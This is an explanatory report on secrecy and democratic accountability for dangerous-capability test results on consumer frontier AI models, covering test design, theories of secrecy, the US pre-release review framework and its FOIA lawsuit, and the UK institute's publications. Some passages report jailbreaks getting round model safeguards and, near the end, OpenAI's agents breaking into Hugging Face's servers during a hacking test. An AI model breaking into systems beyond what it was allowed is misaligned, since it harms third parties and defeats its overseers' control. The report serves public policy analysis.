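# Democratic accountability when risk findings about consumer AI products are secret

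## Secret risk findings and what democratic accountability asks for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and a few governments, test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. A risk finding is a result of this testing that shows what serious harm a model could cause or help someone cause. Some risk findings appear in the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, also called a system card or model card. Others are known only to the company, a government agency, or both.

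Governments have long kept secrets about dangerous technology, but frontier models are consumer products, while much of that earlier technology was never sold to the public. By early December 2026, OpenAI was telling reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and that over 100 million of them were paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site DoNews in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). In July the company had announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Google's Gemini, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude also have users, many of whom presumably use ChatGPT too.

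People disagree about what developers and governments owe this public. Some would publish the risk findings, some would leave them to officials who scrutinise them on the public's behalf, and others would publish the rules and conclusions but withhold the hazardous detail.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break the testing procedure into four steps. Testers work out how a model could cause harm, design a proxy task as a safer stand-in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to complete the task. If the model succeeds, its success triggers an action, such as delaying the release until the developer has dealt with the risk.

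The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes the main kinds of test in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In automated tests, the model answers a set of questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a task with many steps, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it has to find something hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists interact with the model to probe its abilities and safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. AISI starts with the automated tests, which take a few days, and moves to slower ones if the results look worrying. The most thorough tests can take several weeks.

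A reassuring test result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. AISI considers the science of testing too immature to certify any model as safe. A model that fails a proxy task may still be dangerous, because the testers may have failed to elicit the ability or the dangerous version of the task may have a shortcut that nobody thought of. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions behind these tests. A risk finding is therefore an expert judgement that other experts could dispute if they saw it.

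The developer knows the most, and outside testers know a good deal less. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that these testers can often only query the model and read its outputs, often cannot verify what the company tells them about it, and get days rather than weeks to test it. AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Governments learn what their own testers find and what developers tell them. Users have only the safety report, if there is one.

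### Kinds of secrecy

*Secrecy and oversight in the European Union* (Abazi, 2015) defines secrecy as intentional concealment, which distinguishes it from ignorance. If nobody tested a model for a given ability, the result is unknown rather than secret. A finding that does exist can stay out of public view in several ways.

Classification is a formal government decision that disclosure would damage national security, and it makes unauthorised disclosure punishable. For example, the US government uses a classified threshold to choose which models it reviews before release under Executive Order 14409. An agency can also withhold an unclassified document without such a decision, for instance because it records internal deliberation or contains a company's trade secrets. In the United States, anyone can contest that refusal under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives a right to federal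 records unless one of nine exemptions applies.

Under commercial confidentiality, a company keeps its own results private and uses contracts to stop staff and outside testers from disclosing them. FOIA doesn't apply to these results because it covers only federal records. If the company later sends a result to an agency, the result becomes a federal record, but the agency may still withhold it as a trade secret.

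Finally, a developer may fail to publish findings because the safety report is late or someone left out a test. This isn't necessarily secrecy by Abazi's definition, though readers of the report can't tell whether an omission was deliberate. A late report also needs a different remedy from a classified one, namely a deadline rather than declassification.

### One finding at five levels of detail

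A risk finding has parts that can be published or kept secret separately, though people who argue about secrecy tend to treat it as a single thing. Suppose a developer and a government institute test a new model, Model M, for its ability to attack the software that controls water-treatment plants.

| Level of detail | What it contains in the invented case | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
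| That a test exists | The developer and the institute tested M for attacks on water-plant software. | Ask for the result |
| The rules and threshold | M gets 20 attempts on a simulated plant. If it takes control in 5 or more, the developer must add safeguards before release. | Argue that the bar is too high or too low |
| The conclusion | M stayed below the threshold, and the developer released it. | Check that the release followed the rule |
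| The supporting evidence | M took control in 3 of 20 attempts; last year's model never did. The testers had five days. | Judge whether the conclusion holds up |
| The hazardous method | The flaw that M exploited and the commands it used. | Repair the software, or attack a real plant |

The conclusion is true but less reassuring than it looks. If M's real success rate were exactly 25 percent, the rate at which the rule calls for safeguards, M would still succeed three times or fewer in more than a fifth of 20-attempt tests by chance alone. Someone who reads "3 of 20" can work this out and ask why the testers did not run 200 attempts, but someone who reads only "below the threshold" cannot.

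Most real disputes concern one row of this table, usually one between the first and last. Hardly anyone wants the attack commands online before the plants have repaired their software, and it is about as hard to think of a good reason for hiding that the test took place. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests unless publication would be unsafe, such as by alerting malicious actors to a new threat. Their demand covers rules and evidence but does not cover the method. Two people who both say they want "transparency about safety testing" may be asking for different documents.

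The rows overlap. AISI notes that detailed work on how a model might cause harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to that harm, so a rule precise enough to debate may reveal part of the method. An attacker can also learn from a score alone that M is worth trying.

### Accountability and three separate harms

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the developer might have to answer to a regulator or a court for releasing M, and the government institute might have to answer to a legislature and, through elections, to voters.

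Under this definition, an institute is not held to account by publishing everything to people who can impose no consequences, or by reporting its conclusion to a forum that cannot question it. A legislative committee that reads the whole file in a closed room and can cut the institute's budget does hold it to account, although voters then have to trust the committee.

Secrecy about risk findings could do three kinds of harm, and they do not always come together.

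Public debate suffers when people argue about policy without facts that would change the argument. Voters might change their minds about how strict the law on AI and infrastructure should be if they knew that M had taken over the simulated plant three times and its predecessor never had. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) acknowledges that people may keep their opinions whatever the facts are, but replies that people taking part in a debate would hardly accept a government's failure to disclose information that could affect their views. His reply is more a defense of their claim to the information than a prediction that it would change their minds.

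Regulation is less legitimate when an authority imposes a decision for reasons that the people subject to it cannot check. Chinen illustrates this with an example from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein's regime was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Neither claim was true, and the invasion cut the debate short. An AI regulator that relies on secret evidence could block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one.

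Consent is less informed when people take on a risk without knowing something they would have wanted to consider. What valid consent requires is a separate question, complicated by the fact that the people who drink the water bear M's risk even if they have never used a chatbot.

If a regulator bans M on secret evidence, no users are left facing a risk they don't know about, but the developer and its would-be customers must accept a decision they cannot examine. A frank warning on M's sign-up page might be enough for users' consent, but it would do nothing for the town downstream of the plant.

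### Thompson's dilemma

Democracy needs publicity to hold leaders to account, but some policies would work badly or not at all if they were public. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) gives the best-known statement of this problem. Such policies "may well be ones to which citizens would consent" if they had the opportunity, but asking them would give the secret away. For example, most people would approve of a test that relies on hidden questions, which stops working once the developer can train a model on the answers.

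A democracy could give up either the policy or the accountability, but Thompson looked for something in between. As Chinen sets out the argument, one way is to delay publication so that the public can judge after the fact. But delay is still secrecy, and somebody has to decide when to allow it. Thompson's answer was second-order publicity, in which citizens and their representatives decide in public which kinds of information may stay secret, who may keep them and for how long. Without ever seeing the commands that M used, they debate and vote on a rule under which testers may withhold such commands until the software's maker has repaired the flaw.

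The idea works because a general rule can usually still work once it is public, even when a particular plan would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of police who plan a surprise operation against a local mafia. They have to keep the date secret, but they can announce that they carry out surprise operations.

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, argues that the right to know and the state's power to keep secrets have the same source. Citizens need information because they must hold their representatives to account, but they have also authorised those representatives to act for them, which includes deciding what is open and what is secret. This argument applies to secrecy that citizens have authorised through law, and is harder to extend to a company because nobody elected it.

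By Chinen's account, Thompson named two kinds of case that second-order publicity does not resolve. In one, even a general discussion of the policy would defeat it. That seems a minor worry here, since governments and companies already say openly that they test for cyber and biological abilities. In the other, which is more troubling, the controversial point is specific to the case, officials cannot reveal it without undermining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. If M's developer had let anyone download the model, nobody could recall it, and the public could not judge from a well-debated rule about withholding attack methods whether this release was a mistake. The remaining options are to trust representatives who review the matter in private or to hold the public debate in general terms. Thompson conceded that neither usually provides adequate accountability.

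### Deep and shallow secrets

Second-order publicity also assumes that people know roughly what might be kept secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) builds on this point by calling a secret shallow when outsiders know that someone is withholding a particular thing, and deep when they don't suspect that the thing exists. A classified threshold is a shallow secret if the government has announced that it exists. If a handful of the developer's engineers had run the water-plant test on their own and told nobody, the result would be a deep secret.

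Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, measured by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how soon they know it. The kinds of people who know can matter more than their number. A few lawyers whose job is to enforce the law may change what happens to a secret more than another fifty intelligence officers would. For M, it would matter whether anyone outside the developer and the testing institute had seen the result.

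A secret's depth also depends on how one describes it, a problem Pozen admits he cannot fully solve. M's developer could say that everyone knows it tests for cyberattacks, so its result was never a deep secret. A water company might answer that it had no reason to suspect anyone was testing attacks on water plants. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second would have led somebody to ask a question.

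That ability to ask is the practical difference, because FOIA requesters have trouble requesting information they do not know exists, as the National Security Archive's blog points out in *What is deep secrecy* (2010). Agencies can deepen a secret on purpose by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds this defensible so long as the public can discuss the permitted grounds for refusal and someone checks how agencies use them.

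Pozen argues that voters cannot authorise deep secrets. People can agree in advance to rules that keep certain things from them, but they cannot meaningfully agree to policies they will have no way to learn about, check or influence. He compares such an agreement to voting to give up the right to vote. The only defence he allows for deep secrets is necessity, as an occasional lesser evil.

Pozen applied the distinction to the state, but he took it from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who used it in 1988 to analyse disputes between private parties, especially over contracts. Scheppele held that deep secrets are presumptively unjust, because a person who does not suspect a secret cannot decide whether to look for it. So the distinction fits a company that sells a chatbot at least as well as a government agency that tests one.

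Pozen's main remedy is to require officials to disclose what types of action they have taken, why, and under what legal authority, but not the content. A more ambitious version follows Sweden, where departments list their documents in an official register but may still withhold particular documents. A register of dangerous-capability tests would work the same way. It could omit scores and methods, and a water company that found M's test on the list would still know what to ask for.

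## What the US and UK governments reveal about their AI tests

The reports that a small office in the US Commerce Department chose to publish are the closest the country has come to a public register of dangerous-capability tests. The office started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It stopped publishing in 2026, around the time the White House set up a separate, mostly secret system for reviewing models before release. Its British counterpart, AISI, still publishes some of its results.

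### The Commerce Department's reports

The American office's reports named models and gave scores. In December 2024, the office and AISI reported on their tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release. The American testers gave the model 40 publicly available hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best of the earlier models tested. In September 2025 the office, by then called CAISI, reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

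Reports like these include evidence for their conclusions, so outsiders can argue with them. They could object that 40 challenges is a small set, or that o1's training data may have included public challenges.

But the office had no duty to publish its reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the office's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, so the administration could stop the reports without breaking the agreements.

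*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), dated June 10, relays another outlet's report that the administration had told the office to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. That outlet cited several people familiar with the matter. Congress started asking for the reason in August, and by November the Associated Press was reporting as fact that the office had stopped. The halt is well established, but the claim that the administration ordered it rests on anonymous sources.

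*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, is mainly about the center's independence. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is filling in.

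The worry about altered findings is hypothetical, but now that the office doesn't publish, outsiders would have trouble noticing if findings were altered. The White House didn't answer the agency's specific questions about the office.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, about a week before the news of the halt. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a way to decide which models need review and a procedure for reviewing them.

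To decide which models need review, the agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that assesses "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage, consults other officials and decides whether a model reaches the threshold to be a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST. Section 3 doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, so a model whose only dangers involved those weapons would apparently not be covered.

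The review procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the invented case of Model M and the water plants, the government would get access to M first, then perhaps some utilities and security companies, and then everyone else.

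The order says that the benchmarking process is classified but does not say that the framework is. It also says that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models, which may have led companies to question how voluntary the arrangement was.

The order does not require anyone to publish the framework, list the models that go through it, release any results or report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order also does not define "covered frontier model", and suggested that Congress might consider how much the order leaves unspecified.

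The order partly achieves Thompson's second-order publicity, in which the public decides the rules for secrecy. It discloses that a secret benchmark exists and which official applies it, so the benchmark is a shallow secret that people can argue about. But the order sets no date for lifting the secrecy, and the president made the rule without a vote in Congress.

### The framework's completion and the leaks

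The deadline was August 1. Two days later the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about the secrecy, an unnamed White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

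The official was right that an unclassified document does not have to go on a website. But the official did not say in the reply that publication would do any harm, and nobody was publicly claiming that it would at the time.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people briefed on a meeting that the White House held with companies on August 4. By their account:

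- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either of those conditions.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the framework. It says explicitly that nothing in it should restrict them once they are out.
- During the government's 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
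- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, rather than a single office.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models close to public release rather than early versions. Developers with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out.

If the leak is accurate, the exclusion of open models deserves more debate than it has had. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so the framework seems to leave out the kind of irreversible release for which second-order publicity works worst. Without the document, people can only guess whether there was a good reason. Perhaps open models were not yet capable enough to matter, or perhaps officials thought a voluntary scheme could not reach their developers.

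The vague definition of "state of the art" matters too. A company can ask an official whether the term includes its model, but a state legislator drafting an AI law, or a hospital that wants to be a trusted partner, doesn't know what to ask. The companies under review have therefore seen more of the rules than the public the review is supposed to protect. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the president to release the framework. The White House had still not done so the next day, September 10, CBS News reported.

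### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a US non-profit that works against authoritarianism, requested the framework under FOIA from four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the participation terms, members, and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government set up under the same order to find and fix software flaws.

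Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that neither the public nor Congress has seen the rules, and that this secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether the government grants early access on the merits or out of favouritism. The group says it is not seeking classified information, which includes the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage.

The suit covers only part of the rules for testing, which is less than headlines about secret AI tests might suggest. In the water-plant case, it would reveal who examines M, who gets to use it early, how the government picks them, and under what law. It would not reveal the most sensitive part of the rules, the threshold of 5, or the result that M took control in 3 of 20 attempts.

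Protect Democracy also asked for a fast response. The complaint argues that the records lose value quickly because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and the hidden rules apply again to each release. FOIA is badly suited to that pace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal request backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that even simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average.

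The complaint compares this with what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. On August 26, about six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on it, and the independent evaluator METR published its own analysis. As the complaint points out, these evaluators could not know whether the government's review tests for the same failure.

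The White House science office released the first documents, totaling 132 pages, in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes page after page of grey blocks. Marcus could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the conversation.

That month Protect Democracy also narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On October 30 the National Cyber Director's office refused on behalf of all four agencies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite an agreement reached in September. That agreement may not have been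 a promise to disclose. Protect Democracy's lawyer had told Marcus that she expected to agree a production schedule, which commits the government to answering by a certain date rather than to releasing anything.

### The 30 withheld records

The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all. Its refusal letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index on its site, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises them.

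| Withheld records | Date in 2026 | Pages | FOIA exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The public learned from the list of refusals that the framework is seven pages long and that the government had cleared partners for early access to at least one covered model. The first message listed is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials seem to have started choosing partners before they finished the rules. This fits the complaint's claim that OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government. The list also turns some deep secrets into shallow ones, because anyone can now ask about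 28 messages that few outsiders could have known existed.

Protect Democracy asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, and the government offered only the draft order. That draft predates the signed order and reportedly includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. There may be no separate legal memo, or the search may have missed one. The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

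FOIA's exemptions are supposed to be narrow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in another case that courts read the law in favour of disclosure and that the agency has to justify withholding. An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but the government says these 60 pages have no such part.

*Exemption 5* protects internal deliberations and privileged communications. The letter cites the privileges for legal advice, presidential communications and the deliberative process, the last of which covers drafts and advice that come before a decision. These grounds make sense for a draft order under discussion with lawyers. They fit the framework less well, because a finished policy is normally no longer part of the deliberation, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents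 too.

*Exemption 4* protects confidential commercial information. The government says it selected the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Customer lists are a familiar kind of trade secret, so this may be the easiest claim to defend. But the choice of partners would also reveal any favouritism.

Exemption 3 applies secrecy rules from other laws, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) explains. The letter relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It is much less clear whether the Act also protects a procedure that the government wrote itself.

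The claim of *Exemption 1*, which covers classified information, is the most surprising, given what the White House official had said in August. According to the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) said in an unrelated FOIA case that the exemption applies to information that meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the government's general classification rules, and is properly classified under them. An agency therefore can't use it merely because a document is sensitive.

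The conflict between the exemption and the official's remark has a few possible explanations. The official may have been wrong or speaking loosely, and an anonymous comment to a reporter doesn't determine a document's legal status. The seven pages may include some classified detail, such as the threshold, though one would then expect the government to black out that detail and release the rest. Or someone may have classified the framework after August 3. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only document by document and with a senior official personally involved.

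Officials went through the framework with company staff on August 4. If it was already classified then, those staff would normally have needed security clearances to see it. Before the refusal, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that sharing the framework with private companies suggested it was not classified.

A judge could resolve this by reading the seven pages in private, though courts tend to defer to agencies on national security. Until a court rules on the government's claims, they are only one side of the argument. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no such ruling in the documents it had reviewed by November 6.

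### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI publishes more than the US government now does, but selectively. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of testing and gives most results in aggregate. For example, models could complete about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Such figures help voters debate how strict the law should be, because they can see how fast the danger is growing. The figures are less useful to someone choosing a chatbot, or to a water company that wants to know about one model.

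AISI has sometimes gone further and named the model. In April 2026 it published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Because AISI gave the number of attempts, readers can work out that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even a 7 percent rate would be alarming, since an attacker can try many times.

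The institute has also been honest that it cannot release all of its results, so the unpublished ones are not entirely deep secrets. But when AISI says nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it didn't test the model, found nothing interesting, or found something too worrying to publish. An institute that chooses what to publish can also give a misleading picture without writing anything false. A Swedish-style register of tests would partly solve this problem.

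On the five levels of detail, the two governments' practices look like this:

| Level of detail | US until mid-2026 | US since then | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test exists | Public for some named models | The review system is public, but the government does not name the models in it | Public for some named models |
| The rules and threshold | Some methods public; no threshold for release | Benchmark and threshold classified; framework withheld but partly leaked | Some methods public; no threshold for release |
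| The conclusion | Public for some named models | Not published | Public for some named models |
| The supporting evidence | Some scores and comparisons | Not published | Scores for some models, aggregates for others |
| The hazardous method | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

The hazardous method stays private in all three columns, but every row above it has changed for the United States. The administration might say that the new tests are more sensitive than the old ones because an NSA benchmark could reveal what the agency knows about breaking into computers. That is a plausible reason to hide the test questions, and perhaps the scores, but not to hide how a company enters the review or how the government chooses trusted partners.

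The comparison makes the UK look a little better than it should, because AISI is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. It has no threshold to disclose and no decisions about individual models to defend, so it risks less by publishing a score. The US government has taken on a larger role by helping decide who gets a model first, so the public has a stronger reason to ask for the rules.

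## The case for publishing risk findings about products the public uses

On September 9, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking for the release of the American framework. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, conservative-leaning groups such as Americans for Prosperity signed alongside Public Citizen and Free Press, though these organisations disagree about almost everything else in technology policy.

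People who favour publication argue that developers have a duty to tell people about the risks they expose them to, and that voters cannot judge a policy without knowing the facts behind it. Both claims rest on a principle from eighteenth-century philosophy. Supporters also argue that publication lets outsiders catch errors and favouritism, and helps people prepare for a capability. Those two claims depend on what publication achieves in practice.

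### The publicity principle

Immanuel Kant set out the principle in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the rule that someone acts on. The test is whether the rule could still work if everyone knew it.

Suppose the developer of Model M has a rule to hide what the model can do to water plants because people would object if they knew. Announcing the rule would defeat it, since people would then know there was something to object to. A rule to hide the attack commands until the software's maker has fixed the flaw would work just as well if announced, and most people who drink the water would be glad of it.

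The test has two weaknesses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is a thought experiment, so it can show that a secret policy is unjust without obliging anyone to publish anything. A vaguely worded policy can also pass. For example, "Withhold information when disclosure would do more harm than good" sounds reasonable but could cover nearly any secret.

The philosopher David Luban, whom the encyclopedia cites, gives a reason to make policies public rather than only imagine them being public. Officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if they expect those policies to face it. Luban also suggests that if publicity would defeat a policy, this counts against the policy only when the cause of its defeat has at least some moral justification. For example, a town has such a justification for objecting to a hidden danger, unlike someone who wants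 to attack its water supply.

Sissela Bok, another philosopher, wrote about the ethics of concealment in her early 1980s book *Secrets*. She was more tolerant of secrecy than of lying. Lee, in *Bok*, quotes her view that "every lie stands in need of justification, all secrets do not". But according to King's 1983 review, *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, she also held that secrecy is a form of power and needs careful control. In her view, states and armies could keep some secrets as long as the public constantly debated which types of information they might withhold. Thompson's second-order publicity is close to this idea.

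### What developers owe the people they put at risk

Bok condemned experiments, such as Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, whose subjects did not know what they were taking part in. She put respect for the individual ahead of the freedom to do research.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar complaint in January 2025, objecting that companies developing AI models in secret put people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". A powerful model can endanger strangers before anyone buys it, because thieves might steal it, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals nobody intended. Testing before sale therefore protects people less well than it does with toys, where a choking hazard mainly endangers the family that buys the toy. METR concludes that the public "deserves to know" how a company is reducing these risks, and that independent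 experts should scrutinise its safeguards.

A right to know about safeguards does not include a right to see test results, but the safeguards are hard to judge without those results. If M's developer announced that it had restricted M's access to industrial software, a water company could not tell whether that was enough without knowing how often M had taken over the simulated plant.

### Voters who don't know the facts

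Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes two AI governance researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who argue that deliberate regulation is impossible if the public and many experts "have no idea what is being built". Ball was advising the White House on AI by the time the article appeared.

The coalition applied the argument to Congress, which is considering its own AI laws and would be writing them without having read the administration's rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, applied it to the public, which she said "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" because the government publishes neither the framework nor its evaluations.

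A closed briefing for legislators would address the coalition's point about Congress but not Ibrahim's point about the public. In an election, voters make one choice about a whole package of policies, and someone who wants to challenge a particular threshold or test has to know what it is.

### Errors and favouritism

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". Outside readers can find problems with a company's tests if it publishes them, as OpenAI did with the tests it used to judge whether its model o1-preview could help make biological weapons. An independent analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and was not sure that OpenAI could either. Nobody could have made that criticism if OpenAI had published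 only its conclusion.

Bok worried more generally that when a group keeps outsiders from assessing its work, its members tend to develop poor judgement and an inflated sense of their own importance.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in August 2026 that government evaluations of AI models should give people a second opinion on what the developer says. Secret evaluations cannot do this, in its view, because independent scholars cannot check whether the testers are competent or their assumptions sound. People may suspect that a company has friends in the White House if the government clears its model, and they may be equally suspicious when the government blocks one, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. Cato has no proof of favouritism, but its argument doesn't depend on any, because even a fair administration could not dispel the suspicion without showing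 its rules.

The coalition also worried about competition, because the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A company that knows what the reviewers want can design for it, while its competitors have to guess. This is a good reason to brief the smaller developers, and as The Next Web observes, doing so would solve most of the problem, but the public would be no better informed.

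### Preparing for known capabilities

METR uses image generators as an example. If people know that a model can produce a convincing photograph of anything, they can be suspicious of photographs. Otherwise, someone with access to the model can fool them.

The example is convenient because anyone can take the precaution, but few people could do much with the news that a model can help design a pathogen. Transformer's article argues that such a finding must reach biosecurity experts and government officials immediately. This is plausible, but it only supports telling specialists, so the case for telling everyone else has to rest on what they are owed as citizens or as people at risk.

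### What supporters would keep secret

None of the three main advocates wants everything published.

| Advocate | What should be public | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How a developer decides to build larger models, disclose dangerous capabilities and reduce risks | Some information about models, where publishing it would weaken security |
| Cato Institute | The definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", and the criteria for evaluation | Details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack |
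| Americans for Responsible Innovation and the coalition | The framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details | "Some portions", for confidentiality or national security |

All three ask mainly for rules. Cato also complains that the government does not publish results, and the experts in Transformer's article go furthest by asking for benchmark scores and red-teaming results. The sharpest conflict with current policy is over the evaluation criteria, because Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process and Cato sees no justification for hiding the criteria.

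### Why supporters treat AI differently from weapons

Someone can accept that warhead designs should stay secret and still want AI risk findings published. One reason is that a company testing its own chatbot profits from a reassuring result. Arms manufacturers make profits too, but their main customer is a government that can demand to inspect the goods, which a chatbot subscriber cannot do.

People who use a product every day can act on risk findings themselves, which is another reason to publish them. Someone who learns that an AI agent is prone to break into other systems can stop giving it passwords right away, whereas a person who learns about a flaw in a missile can do little except write to a politician.

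The coalition adds that a government reviewing consumer products has the power "to deny or restrict access for the general public". The government could delay one company's model while a rival's goes on sale. Secrecy about a missile seldom affects which competing products people can buy.

These differences strengthen the public's claim to see the rules and conclusions, but daily use also makes publishing the findings riskier. A would-be attacker may already have an account with the chatbot a finding describes, whereas a finding about a missile is little use to a reader who doesn't have one.

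### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best example for supporters of publication is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Although it was an accident rather than an ordinary test result, the reports on it, like a risk finding, contained evidence of the harm that particular models can do.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. It published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the same week it detected the intrusion and before it knew whose agents were responsible. It had already closed the flaws that let the agents in, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

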